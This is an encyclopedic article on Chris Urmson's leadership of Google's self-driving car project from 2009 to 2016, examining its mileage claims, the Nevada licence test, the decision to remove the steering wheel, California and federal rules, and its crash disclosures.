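# Chris Urmson and Google's self-driving car project, 2009 to 2016

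## Urmson's role and the project's milestones

Chris Urmson is a roboticist who led the engineering of Google's self-driving car project from its start in 2009 and took over the whole project in 2013. He left in August 2016. Four months later the project became Waymo, a company under Google's parent Alphabet that now sells rides in driverless cars. While Urmson was there, it was still a test programme with a few dozen cars at most, almost always with a trained employee in the driving seat. Throughout those years, people argued over whether to remove the human driver, how much Google should disclose about its crashes, and whether its record showed that the cars were safe.

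### From the Urban Challenge to Google

Urmson came from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where he was technical director of the team that won the Urban Challenge in 2007. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held this robot car race on a disused air base in Victorville, California. Urmson recounted in *Progress in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2015) that the cars had to cover 60 miles among other moving vehicles while obeying basic traffic rules, and that six finished. The winning car averaged 14 mph and encountered no pedestrians.

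Google began its own project in January 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, whose Stanford team had won DARPA's desert race in 2005. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the early work was Urmson's. In his *Testimony of Dr. Chris Urmson* (2016) to a Senate committee, he said he had led the technical development since 2009. Carnegie Mellon University (2010), in an article about its own people, described him as one member of Thrun's team of roughly 15, which is compatible with his testimony. CNNMoney reported that Thrun left in 2013 and Urmson became project lead. In September 2015 Google hired John Krafcik, a former Hyundai executive, as the project's chief executive, and Fortune (2015) noted that Urmson would stay on to lead the technical side. His title became chief technology officer.

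Urmson announced his departure on 5 August 2016, in a blog post that Highways Magazine reprinted in full. He said he was leaving because the project had moved from pure research towards a product and he was "ready for a fresh challenge". The New York Times reported, according to Autoblog (2016), that he was unhappy with the project's direction under Krafcik and had quarrelled with Larry Page, Google's co-founder. Urmson later told Bloomberg that he wasn't frustrated with the project's progress, but he declined to say why he had left, according to the Daily Herald. His denial leaves open whether he disliked the project's direction. Two other veterans, Jiajun Zhu and Dave Ferguson, left at the same time. One former member of the team attributed the departures to a "seven-year itch" and the strain of watching rivals make announcements while Google slogged through testing.

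### How the cars drove

Each car had a spinning lidar on its roof that measured the distance to surrounding objects with laser light. The model Urmson described from the Urban Challenge swept 64 lasers around the car and took over a million measurements a second. Google used the same kind of sensor, which cost $80,000 according to a reporter who rode with Urmson for Northern Public Radio's *When The Car Is The Driver* (2012). Radars covered the front, back and sides, and a camera detected traffic lights and pedestrians. The sensors overlapped so that one might detect what another missed.

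The cars also relied on detailed maps, which people had made beforehand by driving the roads. Because the maps recorded the fixed parts of a street, the computer could focus on whatever was moving. The software used patterns learned from hundreds of thousands of miles of driving to predict what each cyclist, pedestrian or car would do next. It planned a path based on those predictions, and the car reacted if a road user did something else.

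Google called it autonomous mode when the car drove itself while a trained employee, the safety driver, sat at the controls, watching and ready to take over. The car was in manual mode when the safety driver drove, and the difference matters a good deal for the mileage figures.

### What the mileage figures count

Google's founders, Page and Sergey Brin, first challenged the engineers to have a car drive ten 100-mile routes in California, each without human intervention. The team finished one by December 2009 and the last in 2010, according to Waymo's *In the driver's seat* (2020). A second early target was 100,000 autonomous miles, some of them on the twisty road from Santa Cruz to San Luis Obispo. Urmson admitted in his farewell post that the first trips "were not exactly smooth". The team learned, for example, that the car should slow down before a turn.

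When Google disclosed the project in October 2010, its cars were reported to have driven more than 1,000 miles with no human intervention, which matches the ten routes, and more than 140,000 miles with what Carnegie Mellon called "only the slightest human help". The larger number is more impressive but vaguer, because nobody said how slight the help was or how often it came.

In August 2012, Google's *The self-driving car logs more miles on new wheels* announced the next milestone, 300,000 miles "of testing", with about a dozen cars on the road at any given time. This milestone is similarly imprecise, because the wording leaves open whether the software drove all of those miles. Staff had ridden in pairs until then, but the post also announced that team members would start using the cars alone, for commuting among other things.

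In April 2014, Urmson wrote in a post titled *The latest chapter for the self-driving car* that the cars had driven nearly 700,000 miles autonomously. Almost all of those miles were on freeways. A Google spokeswoman told the Associated Press, in *Driverless cars are mastering city streets* (2014), that the cars had driven "more than 10,000" miles on city streets, which could be as little as one mile in seventy. Urmson said it would not be easy to calculate the city total more exactly.

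Urmson gave a figure of 1.8 million miles in both 2015 and 2016, but only the later figure was for autonomous driving alone. Google (2015), the first of the company's monthly reports, issued that June, listed 1,011,338 miles in autonomous mode and 796,250 in manual mode, a total of 1,807,588. The following month, in Google's *Q&A with Chris Urmson* (2015), Urmson spoke of "1.8 million miles of autonomous and manual driving", which included the miles that people had driven. The 1.8 million miles in his farewell post of August 2016 were all autonomous, so a reader who compares the two totals could miss the nearly 800,000 miles that the software had added in between. Reading the 2015 figure as autonomous miles alone overstates them by almost 80 per cent.

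In March 2016, Urmson told the Senate committee that the cars had driven 1.4 million miles autonomously. The fleet then consisted of 23 modified Lexus SUVs and 33 of the small prototypes later known as Firefly, and it was also testing in Austin, Texas, and Kirkland, Washington. Based on these rounded totals, the cars drove about 10,000 autonomous miles a week for most of 2015 and roughly twice that by the summer of 2016.

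The company liked to convert miles into years of human driving, but its conversion rates were inconsistent. Urmson equated 1.4 million miles with 108 years in March 2016 and 1.8 million with 150 years in August. *Waymo*, a page by X, the Google research laboratory that housed the project, equates "over two million" miles with 300 years. The first conversion assumes a person drives 13,000 miles a year, and the last assumes about 7,000. The mileage figures are safer to quote, though they don't measure how safely the cars drove.

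### The Nevada licence test

All of those totals came from Google. Up to September 2014, a government body had tested the cars on open roads only once, on 1 May 2012, when Nevada's Department of Motor Vehicles examined a self-driving Prius in Las Vegas. Urmson sat in the driver's seat, with his colleague Anthony Levandowski beside him and two state examiners in the back, and the car passed. Popular Science's *Nevada Issues a Driver's License to Google's Self-Driving Car* (2012) said that the applicant "had to drive flawlessly" and now had a licence to drive "with no human intervention".

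Two years later the journalist Mark Harris obtained the driving log and related e-mails under freedom of information law. His *How Google's Autonomous Car Passed the First U.S. State Self-Driving Test* gave a rather different account of the test. Google had mapped the area beforehand, picked the route with the state's agreement, and set limits on the road and weather conditions. Its engineers had to take control twice during the 22 km (about 14 miles) drive.

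The Prius did well in ordinary traffic. It stopped for pedestrians, merged onto a freeway and dropped back when a bicycle weaved in front of it. Bruce Breslow, then head of the department, found it "perhaps overly cautious approaching some lights". When it then reached a road half closed for construction, it switched back and forth between autonomous and manual mode and braked to a halt, and Urmson had to take over. The second examiner, Nancy Wojcik, recorded that the car also needed help with some turns but did not note the circumstances.

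The test included no roundabouts. Google had warned the state that they were "particularly challenging", and Breslow reasoned in an e-mail that the department couldn't fail an applicant over something the applicant said the car could not yet do. That was fair for this licence, since Nevada was licensing tests, Google kept a person at the wheel, and the car went through a second drive in Carson City before a committee approved it. But the result was much weaker evidence that the car could drive itself around Las Vegas than the coverage suggested. Google made little use of the licence, which expired in May 2013, and did not renew it for at least eight months.

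### From freeways to city streets

The project had mostly put off problems like the half-closed road. According to X, the team worked on freeways first because they are simpler. The car has to stay in its lane, hold its speed and not hit the car in front. Urmson told the senators that between 2011 and 2013, employees would drive to the freeway by hand, switch on autonomous mode and monitor the car until their exit.

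The employees who commuted this way enjoyed it, but the team concluded that it could not rely on people to keep watching the road. In 2013 it decided to build a fully self-driving car that would never need a person to take over. Such a car had to handle city streets, because hardly any trip begins and ends on a freeway, so the team moved most of its driving to Mountain View, where Google is based.

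In arguing for the value of city driving, Urmson wrote in his April 2014 post that a city mile is "much more complex than a mile of freeway driving", with hundreds of objects moving under different rules in a small area. He said in the 2015 interview that nobody can program a response to every possible situation, so the technology has to learn general responses, and it gets better as the cars meet more situations. If that is right, the technology learns more from a mile with crossing guards and double-parked lorries than from a mile of steady cruising.

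Urmson's evidence was that the cars could now handle "thousands of situations" that they could not have handled two years earlier. This evidence is weak because he did not define a situation or give a failure rate. The list of remaining faults is more informative. The Associated Press reported that in April 2014 the cars still needed human help with right turns on red, rain and fog, and the gestures drivers use to let one another in. At four-way stops, they sometimes waited while other cars edged out ahead.

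### His forecasts and what came of them

Brin had predicted in 2012 that the public would get the technology within five years. Asked about this in April 2014, Urmson called 2017 "a pretty great time frame" for people living near Google's headquarters to expect access, though in what form remained to be seen. He also wanted the technology available by 2019, because his son, then 10, would be able to drive in about five years. He returned to this in the 2015 interview, describing his motive for the work as making sure that his son, by then 11, would not be getting a licence in four and a half years.

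These were hopes more than predictions, and the dates were later dropped. In March 2016 Urmson told the senators only that Google would like to try other cities and harder weather, run pilot programmes and, if the technology developed as hoped, work with partners to bring it to the public. Reuters' *Google Loses A Top Self-Driving Car Executive* (2016), though, quoted him as having gone from hoping it would happen to "knowing it will happen". Google said it had no timetable.

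Waymo started testing without a safety driver in the autumn of 2017, in Chandler, Arizona. It opened a service without safety drivers to the general public around Phoenix in October 2020, three years after the first of Urmson's dates and some months after his son could have had a licence. The service was also in Arizona rather than California, where Waymo did not apply for the last permit it needed to run driverless taxis until December 2022. Sceptics also got the timing wrong. David Alexander, an analyst at Navigant Research, told the Associated Press in 2014 that self-driving cars would not be commercially available until 2025. If paid rides count, his prediction was about five years too late, a larger error than Urmson's. Urmson's undated prediction of 2016 has held up best, because the service did spread through pilots and from one city to the next.

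Waymo, as the project is now called, served 14 cities in September 2026, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026), and 15 metropolitan areas by November. In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 357,000 a week, according to state data in Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). Nearly half of the miles its cars drove there were without a passenger. The whole fleet had roughly 4,000 cars in October, and Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, relayed a report that the company aimed to have five times as many within 14 months. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 200 million miles without a human driver, more than a hundred times the project's autonomous total when Urmson left.

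On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Six days earlier, three of the cars had driven into a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, the latest of several incursions into construction zones. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market but kept operating on city streets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The project had begun on freeways because they were easier to drive. But construction had already stopped the Prius in Las Vegas in 2012, and Google wrote in a post that August that its cars had yet to master temporary construction signals.

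## The decision to remove the driver and the steering wheel

A trial of its self-driving cars on employees' freeway commutes led Google to decide to do without a human driver. The company described the trial in its monthly report for October 2015, in an essay now online as Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015).

### The employee trial

In the autumn of 2012, Google lent some of its Lexus SUVs to employees from outside the project team who had volunteered. It told them that the technology was at an early stage and that they had to pay attention all the time. The volunteers signed forms promising to do so, and they knew they would be on camera.

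The volunteers found their commute less tiring, and one woman now had the energy to exercise and cook dinner for her family. But people also stopped watching the road. One man turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone. Urmson told reporters that some employees "would basically trust the technology more than it was ready to be trusted", as quoted by Pritchard (2014) in *Google to build prototype of truly driverless car*.

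Google considered adding features to keep drivers alert but decided against it. In Popular Science's *A World Without Steering Wheels is Google’s Best Idea Yet*, Urmson described the alternatives as "debugging the human" or taking a bigger step towards a fully self-driving car. More generally, he said in an interview published by the Rockefeller Foundation that people make much more progress when they think about changing the world than when they pursue a "minor delta improvement".

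He also had a reason independent of the trial, which was that driver assistance does not help people who are blind or too frail to drive, because a human driver must still supervise while the automation steers and brakes.

The trial is good evidence that people stop paying attention. These volunteers had made a written promise to their employer and knew about the camera, so ordinary car owners would probably behave worse. But Google did not say how many people took part, how often they looked away, or whether anyone failed to take over when the car needed it. It also did not report testing any remedy, so the trial can't rule out that one would have worked.

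### The 17-second finding

Urmson cited a study to support the decision. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute had run it for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that sets vehicle safety standards. In Senate testimony in March 2016, he said that people in partially self-driving cars "took up to 17 seconds" to respond to alerts and take control. Google's monthly report had given the same figure and added that a car at highway speed covers more than a quarter of a mile in that time.

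The 17-second figure is real but less alarming than it sounds, because the people tested had advance warning and little reason to hurry. Blanco, Atwood and colleagues (2015), in *Human Factors Evaluation of Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving Concepts*, put 25 people in a self-driving Lexus on a test track and let them use a tablet computer. The car then sounded a tone and gave a request to prepare for manual control, along with a countdown. This first phase lasted 20 seconds, and more urgent requests followed. People took 17 seconds on average, and 11 of the 25 waited until the first phase was over. When the alert was to take over at once, they needed 2.3 seconds on average, or 2.1 if there was a box in the road.

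Google should have known this. One of its employees co-authored the study, and the lead researcher's slides, published by the Japanese programme SIP-adus (2015), list Google as a vehicle partner.

Another experiment in the study supports Urmson better. The researchers gave people tasks such as writing e-mails in a car they were supposed to supervise, then secretly made it drift out of its lane. With an alert, only one of 54 people had to be told to take control, compared with 23 of 49 without one. The case without an alert is the more dangerous one, because software can't warn anybody about a mistake it hasn't detected.

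In the same experiment, people who were prompted whenever they looked away for two seconds watched the road more than people who weren't. Training drivers and paying them to watch may also help, since Google's safety drivers took an average of 0.84 seconds to respond when they were needed.

### The case for driver assistance

Carmakers were already selling features that kept cars in their lanes and helped them avoid crashes. Pritchard reported in 2014 that they expected a driver to "jump in should trouble arise", and that several planned to sell cars by 2020 that could drive themselves under certain conditions. This approach is attractive because each feature can start preventing crashes as soon as it works, without waiting for a fully self-driving car to be finished.

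In a plan Tesla published in July 2016, its chief executive, Elon Musk, argued that it would be morally wrong to delay the company's driver assistance system, Autopilot, for fear of bad press or lawsuits, because it was already safer than a person driving alone if people used it correctly. He also expected the system to improve with use, and said that Tesla was learning from more than 3 million miles of driving a day. Google's test fleet was then driving roughly a thousandth of that distance in autonomous mode.

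Invented numbers help show where the two sides disagreed. Suppose the software makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles, and a half-attentive driver catches nine out of ten. The car then crashes once every 100,000 miles. Without the driver, it would crash ten times as often, so inattention alone is no reason to remove the driver. Now suppose the software becomes ten times better and the driver, seeing it work so well, stops watching altogether. The car still crashes once every 100,000 miles, so it is no safer than before.

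Urmson's argument is strongest against a car that drives well enough for its driver to stop paying attention but not well enough to do without a driver. It doesn't show that Google's software was good enough to replace the driver in 2015. His observation that human error accounts for 94 per cent of US crashes doesn't show this either, because software also makes errors.

### Firefly

In May 2014, Google announced in *Just press go* that it planned to build about a hundred small electric cars with no steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal. Each would have two seats with belts, buttons to start and stop, and a screen showing the route. Google hoped to have the cars on public roads within a year and eventually to provide them to selected members of the public. Mark Reuss, then head of product development at General Motors, joked that he could wear the car as a hat, but he also said Google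 could be "a very serious competitive threat" if it set its mind to the business.

Nobody inside a Firefly could take over if a part failed, so Google built in backups for the brakes, the steering and the computers. To protect pedestrians, it padded the front with a foam-like material, made the windshield flexible, and fitted side mirrors that broke away easily. The software drove defensively, keeping out of other drivers' blind spots and pausing for 1.5 seconds after a light turned green in case someone ran the red.

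Google capped Firefly's speed at 25 mph, which made crashes less severe and put the car in a federal class of low-speed vehicles that don't have to meet every standard for ordinary cars. Firefly had no airbags, for example. When asked whether Google had crash-tested the car, Urmson said only that it met the company's own safety measures, according to Nextgov's *Google's New Self-Driving Car Is About to Hit the Streets*. Google tested the car's endurance on a rig that shook it for 18 hours a day. On a closed course at a former air base, staff threw beach balls in front of the cars and had people pop out of canvas bags.

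Firefly reached public roads in the summer of 2015 with a steering wheel. Urmson (2015) explained in *Green lights for our self-driving vehicle prototypes* that California required manual controls in test cars, so Google added a removable wheel and pedals and put a safety driver on board. By March 2016 the fleet had 33 Fireflies, a third of the number planned.

### Steve Mahan's ride

Google removed the controls and the safety driver for one trip in Austin, Texas. On 20 October 2015, Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode alone in a Firefly through a neighbourhood there, without a police escort or a closed course. The Firefly handled four-way stops, a school bus, a pedestrian with a pushchair and left turns across traffic, according to Waymo's *On the road with self-driving car user number one*. Mahan had sat in the driver's seat of a Google Prius in 2012, with a test driver beside him and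 a police escort, and had ridden again in 2014 in a closed parking lot.

Google did not announce the ride until December 2016, when the project became Waymo. The team member who wrote that account had invited Mahan and watched from the pavement. He wrote that he was "confident" the technology could handle "even the most challenging situations", and cited six years of work. Waymo's *From post-it note to prototype* credits Firefly's capabilities and backup systems. Neither account gives a failure rate, the number of rehearsals on the route, or the standard the car had to meet before Google let a passenger ride alone. Google may have had a rigorous test, but it has not described one. A single successful trip is very weak evidence of safety, since a car that crashed on one trip in a hundred would still complete most trips safely.

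In March 2016, five months after the ride, Urmson told the senators that "for now" test drivers were aboard all of Google's vehicles. Later accounts don't contradict this description of the fleet at the time. But his written testimony left out the ride, even though he was asking Congress to allow cars without drivers. The senators could reasonably have wanted to know that Google had already sent out a car with a blind passenger and no driver, and how it had decided that this was safe.

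### The dispute over the rules

Texas law didn't forbid a car without a steering wheel or pedals, but getting permission in California was harder. Google had pushed for the state's 2012 law on self-driving cars, which required the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to write rules for public use by the start of 2015. The department missed the deadline. *Google antsy as California slow on self-driving car rules* (Pritchard, 2015) reports that the department wanted Google to prove that the cars already drove as safely as people. As evidence, Google offered more than 3 million miles of computer simulation a day, an analysis of which parts might fail, and its record on the road. NHTSA held at the time that states should require a licensed driver who could take control.

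The California DMV released its draft rules on 16 December 2015. They required a licensed driver with a special certificate, who would monitor the car at all times and be responsible for any traffic violation. An outside organisation would test each model. Under a three-year permit, manufacturers could lease the cars to the public but not sell them. The draft left driverless cars to later rules. Manufacturers first needed "more experience in testing driverless vehicles on public roads", according to the DMV's *Summary of Draft Autonomous Vehicles Deployment Regulations* (2015).

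John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group that often criticised Google, said the department "did exactly what they should do, which is put the public safety first" (Pritchard, 2015, *Eye on safety, California sets rules for self-driving cars*). In Consumer Watchdog's *California DMV Proposes Ban On ‘Driverless’ Cars*, he called the rules "reasonable limits to protect public safety". The carmakers' alliance did not object publicly, perhaps because its members were adding automation gradually, Pritchard suggested. However, carmakers had joined Google in asking to certify their own cars.

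Urmson called the draft "perplexing" in a post quoted by The Next Web's *Google hits back in attempt to stop DMV passing ‘perplexing’ driverless car* (2015). He wrote that it kept the status quo and excluded people who "need to get around but cannot drive". He also had a point about the safeguard, because the draft gave the human driver the same job that Google's volunteers had done badly. It was also unclear how a company could get the experience the department wanted in California, where the rules still required a test driver in every car.

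Still, the department had the better argument on the main question. Even an inattentive driver catches some mistakes, and Google wanted permission to remove that backup but had not published evidence that the cars were safe without it.

Google had asked NHTSA how federal standards applied to a car without a human driver. NHTSA (2016) replied to Urmson on 4 February that it would treat the self-driving system as the driver in the design Google had described. It also agreed that no federal standard expressly requires a steering wheel.

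This was a limited victory for Google. The brake standard requires a foot control, and the lighting standard requires a headlamp switch that the driver can work by hand or foot. NHTSA said it could not waive these requirements through interpretation, so Google would need new rules or an exemption. For other requirements, the agency had no way to test whether software could "see" a warning light or operate a control. In its letter, NHTSA took Google's description of the car as given and made no finding that the car was safe. In a statement quoted in Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Rules Key to Driverless Car Future* (2016), Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx said the burden of proof remained with manufacturers.

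Urmson took the remaining problem to the Senate in March. He asked Congress to let the transportation secretary use a "prompt and transparent process" to approve new technology that was at least as safe as existing standards required. He argued that some of those standards could make a self-driving car less safe, because a passenger with access to the controls might interfere. He also complained that 23 states had introduced 53 bills on self-driving cars in two years, with no common definitions. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2017 that would have allowed many more exemptions, but the Senate did not pass it.

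California revised its draft rules in September 2016, soon after Urmson left. The new draft dropped the ban on cars without steering wheels and pedals and let highly automated cars operate without a licensed driver, as R Street Institute's *California’s draft self-driving car regulations* described. The next version let manufacturers certify their own driverless cars, according to IEEE Spectrum's *California Gives the Green Light to Self-Driving Cars*. The final rules, which took effect in April 2018, gave Google most of what it wanted.

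### What happened to the driver and the wheel

Waymo replaced Firefly in 2017 with Chrysler Pacifica minivans, which had ordinary controls and could travel at full speed. It said it had always meant Firefly as a platform for learning, which fits Urmson's remark in 2015 that the car was "a first learning step", but the 2014 plan for a hundred cars and a public pilot had been more ambitious. Waymo later carried passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, as Urmson had believed possible, but it did so in cars that still had steering wheels.

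Later crashes have also supported his worry about supervision. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major US crashes, blamed the lorry driver's failure to yield and the Tesla driver's over-reliance on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design had allowed the Tesla driver to disengage from driving for long periods. In 2024 NHTSA linked foreseeable misuse of Autopilot to at least 13 fatal crashes. The following year a Miami jury held Tesla one-third responsible for a death in 2019. The driver in that crash was using Autopilot and had bent down to look for his dropped phone while pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control.

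Fatal crashes alone can't show whether driver assistance causes more deaths than it prevents. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, reported in 2024 that it had found little evidence that such systems prevent crashes. It also rated the safeguards against driver inattention in 14 of these systems and found 11 poor. Yet the institute had earlier found that automatic emergency braking cuts rear-end crashes by about half. The carmakers were right that some automation could help people long before a fully self-driving car was ready. The best evidence is for a feature that steps in when the driver makes a mistake, without needing the driver to supervise it.

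Federal rules have changed more slowly than California's. In 2020 NHTSA gave the delivery company Nuro an exemption for a low-speed vehicle that carried no people. In 2022 it rewrote its crash-protection standards to allow for cars without manual controls, but it kept the brake and lighting requirements that had obstructed Google. Amazon's Zoox received an exemption in August 2025 to demonstrate a purpose-built car with no steering wheel or pedals. It began offering free rides in Las Vegas the next month, almost ten years after Mahan's trip.

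## What Google disclosed about its crashes

Outsiders needed to know how often Google's cars crashed, and why, to judge whether the cars were ready to operate without a driver. Until 2015 they had very little of this information.

### Before and after the reporting rule

In August 2011 somebody photographed one of Google's Priuses after a pile-up in Mountain View. Google said that an employee had been driving it manually, and a spokesman told NBC Bay Area that the cars had covered 160,000 miles autonomously "without incident". When Insurance Journal asked for more details for *Google Secretive About ‘Super Safe’ Robot Car Crash* (2011), the same spokesman replied that he couldn't "provide guidance" yet.

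California already required drivers to report any crash that caused more than $750 of damage. *California reveals details of self-driving car accidents* (Pritchard, 2015) found that Google could not say whether it had reported any of its eight crashes up to July 2014. Google also had no damage estimates, because it did the repairs in-house. The California DMV learned of those eight crashes only in April 2015, in a conference call with Google.

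From September 2014, companies testing self-driving cars in California had to report within ten days any crash "originating from the operation of the autonomous vehicle" that injured someone or damaged property. But the DMV kept the reports secret, citing a state law that made accident reports confidential. Consumer Watchdog learned that a report existed when it asked for the department's correspondence with Google. On 4 May 2015, the group wrote to Larry Page and Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, asking for that report and all future ones (Consumer Watchdog, 2015).

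A week later the Associated Press reported that self-driving test cars had been in four crashes since September, three of them involving Google's cars. Urmson responded the same day with a post on the website Backchannel. He reported "11 minor accidents (light damage, no injuries)" in six years and 1.7 million miles of autonomous and manual driving, as quoted in Silicon Republic's *Google self-driving car only involved in 11 minor accidents after roving 1.7m miles*. He added that "not once was the self-driving car the cause of the accident". Other drivers had hit the cars from behind seven times, sideswiped them "a couple of times" and hit one after rolling through a stop sign.

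John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog, who owned Google shares so that he could question its executives, raised the matter at the shareholder meeting on 3 June. Sergey Brin told him the official reports were "basically the summary we've already given you". Brin also cited the privacy of other motorists and disclosed a twelfth crash, which had happened the previous week, according to *Google founder defends accident records of self-driving cars* (Liedtke, 2015). Two days later Google published its first monthly report, with a summary of every crash. Geier (2015) noted in a correction to *Google will now tell everyone when its driverless cars are in a crash* that Google had announced the plan in May, so Simpson's question can't have prompted the report, but his letter and the Associated Press story may well have.

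### The twelve crashes

Google described the list as covering "all accidents since the start of our project in 2009".

| Date | Mode | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 2010 | Manual | A car hit the Prius from behind at a traffic light |
| August 2011 | Manual | An employee running an errand drove a Prius into the back of a stopped car |
| October 2012 | Autonomous | A car hit the Prius from behind at a traffic light |
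| December 2012 | Manual | A car hit the Lexus from behind on a freeway at 20–25 mph |
| March 2013 | Autonomous | A car veered into the side of the Lexus on a freeway at 63 mph |
| October 2013 | Manual | A car hit the Lexus from behind as it slowed for an intersection |
| March 2014 | Autonomous | A car, itself hit from behind, ran into the Lexus in stopped freeway traffic |
| July 2014 | Manual | A car hit the Lexus from behind as it waited to turn right |
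| February 2015 | Manual, just after the driver took over | A car rolled through a stop sign into the Lexus |
| April 2015 | Autonomous | A car hit the Lexus from behind at about 5 mph during a right turn on red |
| April 2015 | Autonomous | A passing car's mirror brushed a sensor |
| May 2015 | Autonomous | A car hit the Lexus from behind at about 1 mph at a red light |

By Google's count, six of the crashes happened in autonomous mode and six in manual mode. The manual-mode crashes include the one in February 2015, when the software braked for an approaching car and the safety driver took over just before the impact. Google repeated Urmson's statement that the self-driving car had never been the cause. His claim refers to the software, since a Google employee clearly caused the August 2011 crash.

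Google classified the February crash as manual because a person had control at the moment of impact. This wasn't misleading here, since the other driver had run a stop sign. But the same method could hide a software error. If the software steered a car into danger and the safety driver grabbed the wheel too late, the crash would count as manual.

Simpson suspected that so many drivers hit the cars from behind because the cars stopped more abruptly than people expected. The list gives his theory little support. In four of the eight rear-end crashes, a person was driving the Google car. In three of the other four, the car was already stationary, and in the fourth, in April 2015, it was just starting to move after stopping to let someone pass. However, Google's summaries rarely include how long a car had been stationary or how sharply it had braked, which one would need to know to test the theory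 properly.

Another weakness of the August 2011 entry is that it leaves out cars a witness reported. She said the Prius had started a chain of collisions involving five cars, including the one she was riding in, according to NBC Bay Area's *Google Blames Human for Robot Car Crash*. Google's spokesman said at the time that he didn't know how many cars there had been. Four years later, the company's summary mentioned only one vehicle besides the Prius.

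### Were summaries enough?

Google had good arguments for publishing summaries instead of the official reports. It wrote those reports itself, so releasing them would add little, and they contained other drivers' names. Its list was also unusually thorough in including bumps that most drivers would never report, such as the brush with the mirror, which caused no damage. Urmson argued that official crash rates leave out millions of such bumps, potentially 55 per cent of all crashes. He also wanted people living near the test routes to understand that some crashes were unavoidable, and ITS International quoted him calling this "important context for communities".

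Brin was mostly right about the official reports. The Associated Press had argued that the DMV was misapplying the confidentiality law, and on 18 June the department gave in and released the reports filed since September. They added little to Google's summaries except exact dates and times and the make and model of the other cars.

His privacy argument was much weaker. The DMV blacked out the names, which Simpson had said he would accept. Delphi, the parts supplier whose test car was in the fourth crash, had already sent the Associated Press its own report, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google acknowledges 11 accidents with its self-driving cars* (2015).

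But Simpson's main complaint, quoted in Consumer Watchdog's *Google Reveals Some Robot Car Crash Details After Repeated Calls*, was that "it's Google's version and they want us to take their word for it". Releasing the official reports couldn't resolve this complaint, because Google had written those too. He wanted to know what the other drivers and any witnesses said.

On 24 September 2015, Consumer Watchdog petitioned the DMV to change the reporting rule. The change would have required companies to call the police immediately after every crash and request an investigation, then give the department copies of any video and recorded data. In August, the group had asked for this material to be made public with personal details removed.

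Sending the police to investigate a 1 mph bump seems excessive. The request for data was more reasonable, because the cars recorded their surroundings in detail and state law already required Google to keep the data from just before and after a collision. The DMV did adopt a smaller suggestion, and on 9 October it began posting every crash report online, starting with nine, of which eight were Google's. Fortune (2015) found in one of them that the car had been stopped at a traffic light for 17 seconds when another vehicle hit it, the sort of detail that Google's early summaries had lacked.

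### The first crash with injuries

On 1 July 2015, during the evening rush hour in Mountain View, a Lexus in autonomous mode was following two other cars towards a green light at about 15 mph. Traffic on the far side of the intersection had stopped, so the first car stopped to avoid blocking the intersection, and the second car and the Lexus stopped behind it. About a second later, a fourth car hit the Lexus from behind at about 17 mph without braking, according to Google's report to the DMV, quoted in The Robot Report.

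The three Google employees in the Lexus complained of minor whiplash, and a hospital checked and released them. The other driver complained of neck and back pain. It was the fleet's fifteenth crash and the first in which Google acknowledged injuries.

Urmson published an account on 16 July with a video reconstructed from the car's sensor data. He wrote that the Lexus had braked normally and that the driver behind had "plenty of stopping distance" but never slowed down. He added that other drivers were hitting Google's cars "surprisingly often" and that the "clear theme" was human error and inattention. He took this as a signal that the cars were "starting to compare favorably with human drivers".

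The sensor data support Urmson's account of this crash. Two other cars had stopped for the same reason as the Lexus, so its stop wasn't unusual, and a driver who doesn't brake at all probably isn't looking. His broader conclusion doesn't follow, because being hit by inattentive drivers doesn't show that the car drives better than they do. That comparison would need crash rates for both.

### The bus

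On the afternoon of 14 February 2016, a Lexus in autonomous mode was driving along El Camino Real, a wide boulevard in Mountain View. It signalled a right turn and moved to the right edge of its lane to pass cars waiting at a red light, but sandbags around a storm drain blocked the way and it stopped. When the light turned green, it let a few cars go by, then began moving back towards the middle of the lane at about 2 mph. A city bus was passing on the left at 15 mph, and the Lexus struck its side.

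Nobody was hurt, including the 15 passengers on the bus. The crash damaged the Lexus's left front fender, a wheel and a sensor. Police did not come to the scene. Urmson signed Google's report to the DMV, according to a San Francisco Chronicle story republished by Consumer Watchdog as *Google Self-Driving Car In Fender-Bender With VTA Bus*.

The software had detected the bus but predicted that it would give way because the Lexus was ahead. The safety driver, who saw the bus in the mirror, also expected it to give way and so didn't intervene. In its February report, now online as Waymo's *Scenes from the streets* (2016), Google wrote that "we clearly bear some responsibility", since the two would not have collided if the Lexus had stayed where it was. It also called the crash "a classic example of the negotiation that's a normal part of driving".

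Urmson was a little more defensive. He told the Associated Press that he believed the Lexus was already moving before the bus began to pass, and that responsibility was "not black and white" (Pritchard, 2016, *Google self-driving car strikes bus on California street*). Stacey Hendler Ross, a spokeswoman for the transit agency, responded to Google's account by saying "you should not pull out in front of a bus", according to a news story republished by Consumer Watchdog.

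Google was quite open about the cause, and its explanation is more useful than the single paragraph it gave the DMV. Several weeks before the crash, it had taught the cars to keep to the right edge of wide lanes before a turn, as human drivers do, so that traffic could pass on the left. This is why the Lexus was behind the sandbags. After the crash, the engineers ran thousands of variations in simulation and changed the software to predict that buses and other large vehicles would give way less often.

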